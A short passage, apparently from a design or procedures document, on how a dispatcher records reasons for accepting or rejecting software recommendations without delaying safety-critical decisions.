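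Filling in the form must not take time the dispatcher needs to make the decision. The software can fill in most fields automatically, and the dispatcher can choose a short reason code when she rejects a recommendation and add the details once the line is safe. Accepted recommendations need the same record, including a reason.
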